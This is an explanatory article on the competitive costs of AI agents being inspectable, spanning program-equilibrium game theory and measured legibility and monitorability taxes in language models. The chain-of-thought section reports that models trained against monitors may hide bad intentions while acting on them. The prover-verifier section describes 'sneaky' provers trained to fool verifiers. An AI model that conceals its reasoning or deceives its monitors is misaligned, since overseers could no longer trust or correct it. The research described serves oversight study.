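# Competitive Costs of Legibility for AI Agents

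## What it means for an agent to be inspectable, and where the costs arise

Legibility is the degree to which one agent can verify how another will behave, before or while dealing with it. An agent is legible, or inspectable, if others can check it in this way, and opaque if they cannot observe or verify how it decides. The distinction also applies to people and institutions, but it matters most for software, because one program can take another's full text as input. Others may cooperate with a legible agent when they would not risk cooperating with an opaque one. But legibility can also have competitive costs. A design that others can check may perform worse than one they cannot, may show a rival the least its owner would accept, and takes time and money to document and read.

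Most of the theory belongs to open-source game theory, which studies games whose players are programs with access to each other's source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) extend it to human organisations in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, arguing that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code. Language models have made the software case practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict what such programs will do, and had model-driven agents play the games. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

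### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Game theorists use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model a deal in which either side can cheat. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two users of a shared computer system who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each is best off if only the other does. The table shows one player's payoff for each combination of moves, using the numbers from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

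| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **The player defects** | 3 | 0 |

We will call these the standard payoffs. Whichever move the other player makes, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Both players therefore defect and earn 0, although they would each earn 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Some papers use other numbers, but the dilemma remains as long as the payoffs keep the same order.

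Promises do not help two opaque agents that meet once, because an agent that means to defect can make the same promise as one that means to cooperate.

Tennenholtz changed what the players choose. In his program game each player submits a computer program, each program receives the text of the other as input, and the two programs then make the moves. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's early account of the computer, in which a program serves both as a set of instructions and as a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that later authors call CliqueBot:

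```
CliqueBot, given the other player's program:
    if its text is identical to CliqueBot's own text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player switches to a different program in order to cheat, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both less than 2. Two CliqueBots therefore form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching to another program. CliqueBot is older than the term, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The programs can read each other before anyone moves, so a player's choice of program affects the other side's move, whereas in the ordinary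 game a player can decide to defect without changing what the other does.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

It also leaves open how the players divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can support any pair of average payoffs that the players can reach with their available moves, so long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 0. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, so that the first averages 0.5 and the second 2.5. This arrangement is stable if both players use programs that play these parts against a matching program and defect otherwise,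 because the first player's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0 if it defected instead.

### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot is brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding one comment, which doesn't change how the program runs, is enough to make CliqueBot defect against an otherwise identical copy. If one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, both defect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason.

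A better program would respond to what the other program does and ignore how its author wrote it. Critch, Dennis and Russell call their version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation":

```
DUPOC(k), given the other player's program:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for one showing that
        the other program cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search finds such a proof: cooperate
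    otherwise: defect
```

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, which can describe what any computer program does. The limit k represents how much effort the reader will spend. DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates if k is too small to fit the shortest proof of that fact, and cooperates once k is large enough.

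If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that really do cooperate with it. Its player therefore never earns −1. Two copies of DUPOC, given a large enough k, cooperate with each other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would fail, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed the result with Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of an argument. According to Levine, how large k has to be is still an open problem.

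DUPOC also tolerates differences in how the other program is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which introduced an earlier version without the length limit, notes that the program cooperates even with versions of itself in other programming languages. CliqueBot and DUPOC are both conditional cooperators, agents that cooperate only when they have grounds to expect cooperation in return, but they accept different grounds.

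### What counts as legible

DUPOC's test suggests defining an agent as legible to a particular reader if that reader can verify, with the effort it is willing to spend, the behaviour on which the reader's decision depends. The same agent can therefore be legible to one reader but not to a less capable one, or legible about only one matter. Critch and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense when they write of "legible (easy-to-verify) cooperation", and they note that DUPOC does not reward a cooperative opponent whose "spaghetti code" it cannot analyse.

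A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports the emphasis on behaviour. They study partial transparency, in which a program learns something about its opponent's program but not exactly which program it is. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player likes. Then the pure equilibria of the program game, those in which nobody randomises over programs, produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection. A player may therefore disclose a great deal about its program and gain nothing if it could still make such a replacement.

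This definition is narrower than the one common in AI safety research. Under Levine's version, an AI system is more legible the better its engineers and outside researchers understand how it encodes concepts. That understanding might help someone predict what the system will do. But a trading partner needs only to establish how the agent will treat it in this deal, and the partner may itself be a program that has no use for an account of the agent's concepts.

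An agent can be simple enough for a person to read in a minute and still be unable to show its opponent that it will cooperate. CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", is as short as DUPOC, with the two moves exchanged. It looks for a proof that the opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit k, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, so CUPOD's player earns −1 and DUPOC's earns 3. CUPOD cooperates because it finds no proof that DUPOC will defect, and DUPOC defects because it finds no proof within its limit that CUPOD will cooperate.

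A record of past conduct also falls short because it verifies an agent's behavior only in the situations observed. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in black-box testing, where an examiner feeds a system inputs and watches the outputs, the designer can change what the system does on every input outside the test set without the examiner seeing any difference. Such tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real thing. A good record is still evidence, and people routinely rely on it, but it supports only a forecast, and the agent's owner can make that forecast wrong by installing a new version.

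Robot engineers call motion "legible" when it reveals a goal. A robot arm reaching for one block among several may exaggerate its path, which takes longer but lets the person beside it tell early which block it will pick up. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, studied when such legibility is worthwhile in tasks where the person and the robot share the same reward. In user studies with 43 participants, people earned more during short interactions with opaque robots, which withheld information about their abilities, than with transparent ones. Because the reward was shared, the person had no reason to suspect deception. A competitor could program its robot to make the same motion to mislead, so the motion would not verify the robot's goal.

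The same weakness affects an agent's explanation of itself. Levine observes that engineers can often follow a current AI system's reasoning only through its chain of thought, the text it produces while working out an answer, and that newer models can increasingly reason without producing any. Because such an explanation is itself an output, it can be used to verify behaviour only if something ties the text to the process that picks the move.

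A program can be public and still be opaque to a particular reader considering a particular deal. If the code runs to a million lines and a counterpart has an hour to decide on the owner's proposal, the counterpart cannot work out from the text what the program will do. If the owner adds a short proof that the program will honour the deal, the program becomes legible without any change to its code, because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Critch and colleagues similarly observe of DUPOC that both programs finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first. Publishing the code still helps, because it lets the reader confirm that the proof is about this particular program.

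Suppose nobody outside a sealed box can see its contents, but the buyer has checked a proof that the box cooperates with every program that provably cooperates with it. The box is then legible in the respect that matters here. Its owner could not swap in a defecting version without invalidating the proof, which closes the loophole in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues. The proof has to cover the right behaviour, since a proof that the box never crashes would not assure the buyer that it cooperates. It also has to apply to the box the buyer is dealing with, and ensuring that without opening the box is a hard engineering problem.

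### Where the costs arise

The two cases show that legibility has costs, which can take different forms. The capability cost is the performance lost because an agent's design must be simple or structured enough to verify. Levine describes a trading bot that outperforms a human trader, although even its creators cannot explain what makes it profitable. An owner required to make the bot verifiable might have to replace it with a strategy that somebody can analyse, and would then lose the difference in profit.

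Being readable weakens an agent's bargaining position when it shows a rival the worst terms the agent will accept. Suppose an agent's code shows that it will cooperate with any program that provably cooperates at least half the time. A rival who reads this before choosing its own program will cooperate exactly half the time. The rival then averages 2.5 and the readable agent 0.5, the same lopsided split as before, though the readable agent does avoid mutual defection.

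The direct costs of legibility are the cost of showing and the cost of reading. The robot's detour and the work of writing a proof for a million-line program are both costs of showing. Reading takes computation. The simplest form of DUPOC searches for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof, though a better search or a proof supplied by the other side cuts this drastically. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, builds such costs into the game by shrinking a player's payoff as its program's running time grows. The cost of reading matters to the legible agent even when its counterpart bears it, because a counterpart that finds inspection too costly may defect.

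These costs should be measured separately because they have different remedies. A simpler design that makes an agent less capable does so even when the agent works alone and nobody inspects it. An agent's bargaining position suffers only when a counterpart reads its limits and can act on them. The cost of disclosing and reading information about the agent grows with the number of inspections, unless one proof can serve many readers.

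Legibility pays when

B − K − L − E > O

where B is what the legible agent earns per encounter, on average, because counterparts can verify its conduct, before any deductions. K is the capability it gives up, L is what it loses in bargaining, and E is what it spends on showing itself and reading others. O is what an opaque rival earns from the same counterparts, free of those costs.

Under the standard payoffs, the value of legibility depends on the counterparts. If they are all DUPOCs, a legible cooperator earns 2 per encounter, while an opaque agent earns at most 0 because DUPOC defects against anything it cannot verify. Legibility is then worthwhile if K, L and E total less than 2. If the counterparts all cooperate unconditionally, an opaque defector earns 3 and a legible cooperator earns 2, so legibility is a disadvantage even when K, L and E are all zero. Against unconditional defectors,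 a conditional cooperator and an opaque defector both earn 0, so legibility is a disadvantage whenever K, L and E total more than zero.

K includes losses outside the deal. An agent that strikes one bargain for every hundred tasks it performs alone is held back by its simpler design on all of them, but gains B only once.

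## Capability lost by agents simple enough to verify

In 2012, participants on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed what an agent would lose by making itself readable. One had argued that an agent seeking cooperation would want to structure its code so that others could easily prove things about it. Another replied that many algorithms have no simpler equivalent, and that an agent that turned itself into a regular expression could do only what regular expressions can do. (A regular expression is a text-search pattern that can find every phone number in a document but can't check whether brackets pair up correctly when they can nest to any depth.) The same participant doubted that one rewrite would be enough, because an agent that suited one counterpart's way of reading code might no longer suit another's.

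Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. No reader can verify the behaviour of every program, so each reader can handle only a limited class of programs.
2. An agent that wants a reader's cooperation has to belong to that reader's class.
3. The programs that do the agent's other work best lie outside the class.
4. An agent that makes itself verifiable therefore works less well than it could.

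The argument's conclusion is the capability loss, K in the inequality for when legibility is worthwhile. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, establishes the premise that no reader can verify everything. The other two premises need separate support.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. Examples are "returns the square of its input" and "cooperates with every opponent". No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has such a property, so computer scientists call the question undecidable.

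To see why, suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program cooperates. Take any other program P and write a new one around it:

```
Wrapper, given any opponent:
    run P
    cooperate
```

The wrapper cooperates if P finishes and otherwise never reaches its last line, so the checker would determine whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for all programs.

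The theorem doesn't limit tests of a program's text. CliqueBot, for example, checks whether its opponent's text matches its own, which takes little computation. But CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an agent must become CliqueBot to gain its cooperation, giving up whatever else its code could do.

The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Anyone can prove that a program consisting of the single line "cooperate" cooperates. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, uses this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. They had argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI because it could run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers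 have verified a whole operating system, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice.

Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs built for checking. One answer to the LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, which asked whether one agent could learn anything reliable from another's code, gives the example of Coq. This programming language accepts a program only if its checker can confirm that the program will finish.

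Restricting agents to a language whose programs always finish does remove some capability. If we number all the programs in the language that take a number and return one, we can define a new program D that, given n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1. D always finishes, because every program on the list does, but it differs from the nth program on input n, so it is not in the language. The language also can't contain an interpreter for all its own programs, because adding 1 to that interpreter's output would give D. This makes the 2012 worry precise. The loss may be small in practice, because the language can still express an interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps. Duclaux and colleagues use one in their Lean version of the program game.

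*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view, arguing from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify a general AI's safe behaviour over all inputs. It also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. However, neither result applies to a question about a single run of a program that is sure to finish. DUPOC only has to determine what its opponent does when given DUPOC's text. If the opponent finishes and cooperates, a complete record of its run is a proof that it cooperates, but every such proof may be longer than DUPOC's limit k.

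*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal on deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input. The question is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. For feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, it is NP-hard, which means that it can be answered, but no known method does so quickly in every case. The paper notes that such results don't rule out restricted systems that are easy to verify.

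Builders could also construct agents from components already proven to have a desired property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that a finite set of such base models and operations generates an infinite family of systems guaranteed to have that property. But all of those systems could be weak. For example, adding different comments to the one-line cooperator produces infinitely many provably cooperative programs that can do no more than the original.

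### What DUPOC pays for a proof

DUPOC gets around Rice's theorem by treating every program it can't prove will cooperate as a defector, including some that would have cooperated. CUPOD makes the opposite error and cooperates with some programs that defect.

The limit k determines how often these errors happen. Critch and colleagues pair CUPOD with a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot fit even this obvious proof, so it cooperates and earns −1 under the standard payoffs. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

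A higher limit makes an alphabetical search much longer. If the proof language has 100 characters, there are 10^20 strings of length 10, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years.

Two copies of DUPOC can cooperate because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch proved for this purpose. The original theorem says that if a system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can prove p itself. Critch's version counts characters. Write □ₙ p for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that

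□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is a proof length that grows faster than any multiple of the logarithm of k. (This growth condition assumes that the effort of checking a proof is proportional to its length.) Then there is a threshold above which the system can prove p(k) for every k.

DUPOC's code satisfies the condition with f(k) = k. Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and DUPOC cooperates, which makes p(k) true. Two copies with a large enough limit k therefore cooperate.

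The proof of the theorem shows how the two programs avoid an infinite regress. Applied to DUPOC, with "short" meaning a length well below k, it goes like this:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a short proof, the two copies cooperate".
2. Suppose Ψ does have a short proof. The system can check that proof, and so can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that the copies cooperate, and the whole thing fits within k characters.
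3. A proof of cooperation that fits within k makes the copies cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, the copies cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. This proof of Ψ has a fixed length except for the characters needed to write the number k. Those increase only with the logarithm of k, so for a large enough k the proof counts as short. It follows from Ψ that the copies cooperate.

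Neither copy has to follow the other's reasoning about its own reasoning. Each needs one finite proof, and the proof grows much more slowly than the limit does, because writing out a limit of a trillion takes only 13 digits.

Agents that randomize their actions can cooperate in the same way. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

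### When a search finds nothing

DUPOC's cooperation with its copy rests on a search that succeeds. It is harder to verify a program whose cooperation depends on a search that fails. Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program they call AntiBot:

```
AntiBot(k), playing against its own copy:
    search all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that
        AntiBot(k) defects against its copy
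    if the search finds such a proof: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Suppose there were a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its copy. AntiBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so no such proof exists, and AntiBot's search fails and it defects. This shows that when a search with limit k fails, a proof of what the program does next may not fit within k symbols. A certificate that a search failed can therefore be longer than any proof the search examined.

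This matters for a program meant to cooperate. CupodTrollBot, another of their examples, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DUPOC, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it at every value of k. But DUPOC cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, within its own limit k, that a search with the same limit fails.

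Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The question is tied to the bounded consistency problem, which asks how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few extra lines would turn a proof of one into a proof of any statement. If a search for a proof of some statement finds nothing, then the system has no proof of a contradiction much shorter than the search limit. A proof that the search failed is therefore also a proof of consistency up to about that length.

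For any fixed n, the system can prove its consistency up to n by checking every case. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0, but it is still not known whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If DUPOC can find its proof, it and CupodTrollBot both cooperate and earn 2 each. If it can't, DUPOC defects and earns 3, and CupodTrollBot earns −1.

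Duclaux and colleagues assume the pessimistic answer in their main results and repeat the analysis with the other. An earlier agent, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had no length limit and got past the same obstacle by reasoning in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent with a length limit can get past it only if the limit is raised.

CupodTrollBot is short and always cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC may be unable to verify this, so simplicity doesn't guarantee legibility. CupodTrollBot could be rewritten without losing capability, because it could compare its opponent's text with CUPOD's directly. The result of that comparison has a short proof, so for a large enough k DUPOC would find the proof and cooperate.

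### Verifying one commitment

In the 2012 exchange, one reply challenged the premise that the whole agent has to fit the reader's class. An agent could set up a transparent routine to control its conduct in one deal and, once the deal is over, return to its usual way of making decisions.

Critch proves a formal counterpart to this using the bounded version of Löb's theorem. He calls an agent G-fair if the proof system can show that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent will cooperate. Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other once their search limits are large enough. The condition covers only this response, so a G-fair agent could also contain a chess engine whose moves nobody can predict, as long as the engine doesn't influence whether the agent cooperates.

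The proof must show that the engine has no such influence, and the separation can fail. The participant who had asked about the cost accepted the reply but worried that a rival might find a bug in the routine, perhaps by creating hidden sub-agents to look for one.

What the agent promises also matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single move that a short routine can make. Levine's trading bot could use such a routine to commit to handing over half its profits. A promise to trade prudently is different, because prudent trading depends on the part of the bot that nobody understands. An agent therefore has to be simple enough to verify only to the extent that the promised conduct depends on its abilities, which may be hardly at all or almost completely.

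### Checking and finding

Another objection is that a reader with modest abilities can verify a far more capable agent if somebody else supplies the proof, since checking a proof takes less work than finding one. For example, in the Lean work by Duclaux and colleagues, language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Nobody has to trust the models, because Lean's small core program checks every theorem.

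A reader given a proof doesn't have to search for one, but still has to read it, and a short proof may not exist. If the pessimistic answer to the consistency question is right, the owner of CupodTrollBot can supply no proof that fits within DUPOC's limit.

One run is enough to show what a program does against a particular opponent, but a claim about its behavior across many situations needs a general argument. Such an argument is easier to give if the program was designed with it in mind. For these broader claims, easy checking helps only if the program's design makes a proof possible.

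### The strength of the reader

A reader with a higher limit can also verify more complex agents, so agents should lose less capability to verifiability as readers improve. In Critch's result on G-fair agents, the search limit includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's program. If the effort to check a proof is proportional to its length, as Critch expects of real theorem provers, the allowance only has to grow slightly faster than the opponent's program. A program ten times as long then requires a little over ten times the allowance, although the time a blind search takes grows much faster.

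More reading power doesn't always lead to more cooperation. Two copies of CUPOD cooperate when their proof limits are too small for any useful proof. When the limits are large, Löb's theorem applies as it does to DUPOC, but the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection, so both defect.

No increase in k removes the gap entirely either. For every k, exchanging the two moves in AntiBot gives a program that cooperates with its copy although no proof within k symbols shows it. A stronger reader could verify this, but two agents can't each be the stronger reader. Equally matched agents may be unable to verify an agent that cooperates because a proof search failed, but they can avoid the problem if, like DUPOC, they cooperate because a search succeeded.

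One proof about an agent's behaviour can serve several readers at once if they all accept the same formal system, whatever language the agent is written in. But Critch and colleagues expect that the more two implementations are allowed to differ, the longer each will take to verify the other. They conjecture that two copies of DUPOC could finish a well-guided proof search and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they leave open how different the two programs could be.

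These objections don't refute the premise that no reader can verify every program, and AntiBot extends it to readers with any fixed limit. An agent must fit the class of programs its reader can verify, but only in the conduct it promises. Whether the best-performing programs lie outside this class, as the remaining premise claims, depends on the task and on what the available readers can check. Rice's theorem doesn't establish that premise, because it shows only that every checker fails on some programs, not that those programs are the useful ones.

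## Measured costs of legibility in current AI models

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much performance a system loses when its developers make it easier to read. Some studies made the model's answers more readable, others examined the reasoning it writes before answering, and others changed the network itself. The studies defined legibility differently and used different readers.

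### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this at OpenAI when they used reinforcement learning to reward models from the GPT-4 family for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, as described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

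To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other, a prover that wrote solutions and a verifier that learned to predict whether they were correct. The verifier was usually trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers added the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process.

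A solution is legible here if the verifier accepts it when it is correct and rejects similar-looking wrong solutions. Legibility to the small verifier also carried over to people. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after each round, and by the end found them as easy to judge as solutions from the model before any reinforcement learning.

The readable prover gained about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the readable prover's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%, so the readable prover solved a quarter fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

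The results also depended on the verifier's strength. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover of the same size can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes. Two rival agents of similar strength would be in a similar position.

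The paper may have overstated the tax, according to its own discussion. The prover had to work out and justify its answer in the same text, so training that text to be readable may have interfered with solving the problem. The experiments covered only one fairly easy set of problems. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its output was still readable.

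### One model to solve, another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built this system with much smaller models. They trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for correctness alone. They then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator was rewarded only if it kept the solver's answer. They also trained a sneaky translator, which received the true answer and was rewarded for arguing convincingly for a wrong one.

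On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and its translated solutions scored 56.9%. When Kim and Lee trained a single model by a method similar to the original one, it scored 22.3%. The loss in accuracy was about 35 percentage points with one model and 0.1 with two. But the single model had to write its proof without first working through the problem, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss.

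The study didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. It reports only that the text became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Running a second model also adds to the cost of every answer.

A translated solution can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned. Legibility is enough for a client who wants one correct answer, but it does little to help a counterpart predict the solver's next move.

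### Readable reasoning and the monitorability tax

Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought. If the training penalises bad intentions in the text, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Developers can avoid this by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, but they then lose any improvement that such training would have brought. Baker and colleagues call this loss a monitorability tax.

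*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways for reasoning to become unreadable. Developers can accidentally grade the chain of thought. Because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, training on one can also change the other. Rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted can make reasoning unreadable too. A model may also do more of its reasoning in internal states and less in text. Preventing this last change may put a developer at the greatest competitive disadvantage, because the change could make models significantly more efficient and capable, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

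### Whether stronger models are harder to read

Directly measuring the competitive disadvantage of legibility would require two versions of a model that differ only in how readable their reasoning is. Most studies instead compare different models to see whether the more capable ones have less readable reasoning.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models answering questions from maths competitions, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. They cut each chain of thought off at successive points and asked two much weaker models to finish the problem from there. They measured legibility by how often the weaker models reached the right answer, averaged over all the cuts.

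The correlation between models' accuracy and their scores for helpfulness to weak readers was −0.39, where −1 would mean that the more accurate of any two models was always less helpful. Controlling for text length changed it only to −0.37. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness.

The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy at 70% and ranked first and third for helpfulness, while Magistral-Small ranked last for helpfulness with an accuracy of 62%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship in so small a group.

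The helpful texts also tended to be long. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B all ranked in the top five for helpfulness, and they averaged between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, with much repetition. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and came seventh. For the three models that wrote more, legibility came with extra text that the reader has to process.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning of five strong models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. The legibility grade measured whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and the coverage grade measured whether the text included every step that person would need to reach the answer. The models scored between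 97% and nearly 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage in the study by Emmons and colleagues, but ranked second to last in the one by Roytburg and colleagues. The results probably differ because the studies assessed legibility for different readers. Emmons and colleagues imagined a user with enough expertise to ask the question, while Roytburg and colleagues used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which may need steps that an expert would fill in.

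Neither study tested models that were trying to mislead their readers. Emmons and colleagues also point out that their grades don't show whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Monitorability as a free gift

Some researchers, including Guan and colleagues (2025) in OpenAI's later work on evaluating monitorability, have found that reasoning becomes easier to monitor early in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the training doesn't reward monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this effect is.

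The researchers trained versions of two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on maths, code, science, instruction following, or a mixture. They rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Their main test inserted a hint into a question to see whether it changed the model's answer. A separate 32-billion-parameter model then read the chain of thought to detect the hint's influence. The monitorability score, taken from Guan and colleagues, multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

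The table shows the score's rise over the first 300 training steps and its change over the next 500, averaged over the two models.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

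Nobody trained the models for these gains, and most of the models were becoming more capable at the same time. But the gains depended heavily on the training data. Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most, even when Xiong and colleagues added them only at the end. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made its reasoning on code problems significantly less monitorable.

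Capability was only weakly and inconsistently related to monitorability. In the smaller model, the two rose together on maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the larger model, they moved in opposite directions on maths and together on code. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily harder or easier to monitor.

The same experiments also revealed some trade-offs. Training the smaller model on instruction following alone substantially reduced its performance. Allowing it up to 8,192 tokens per answer during maths training, instead of 4,096, slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. Training it only on hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, and also produced a weaker model.

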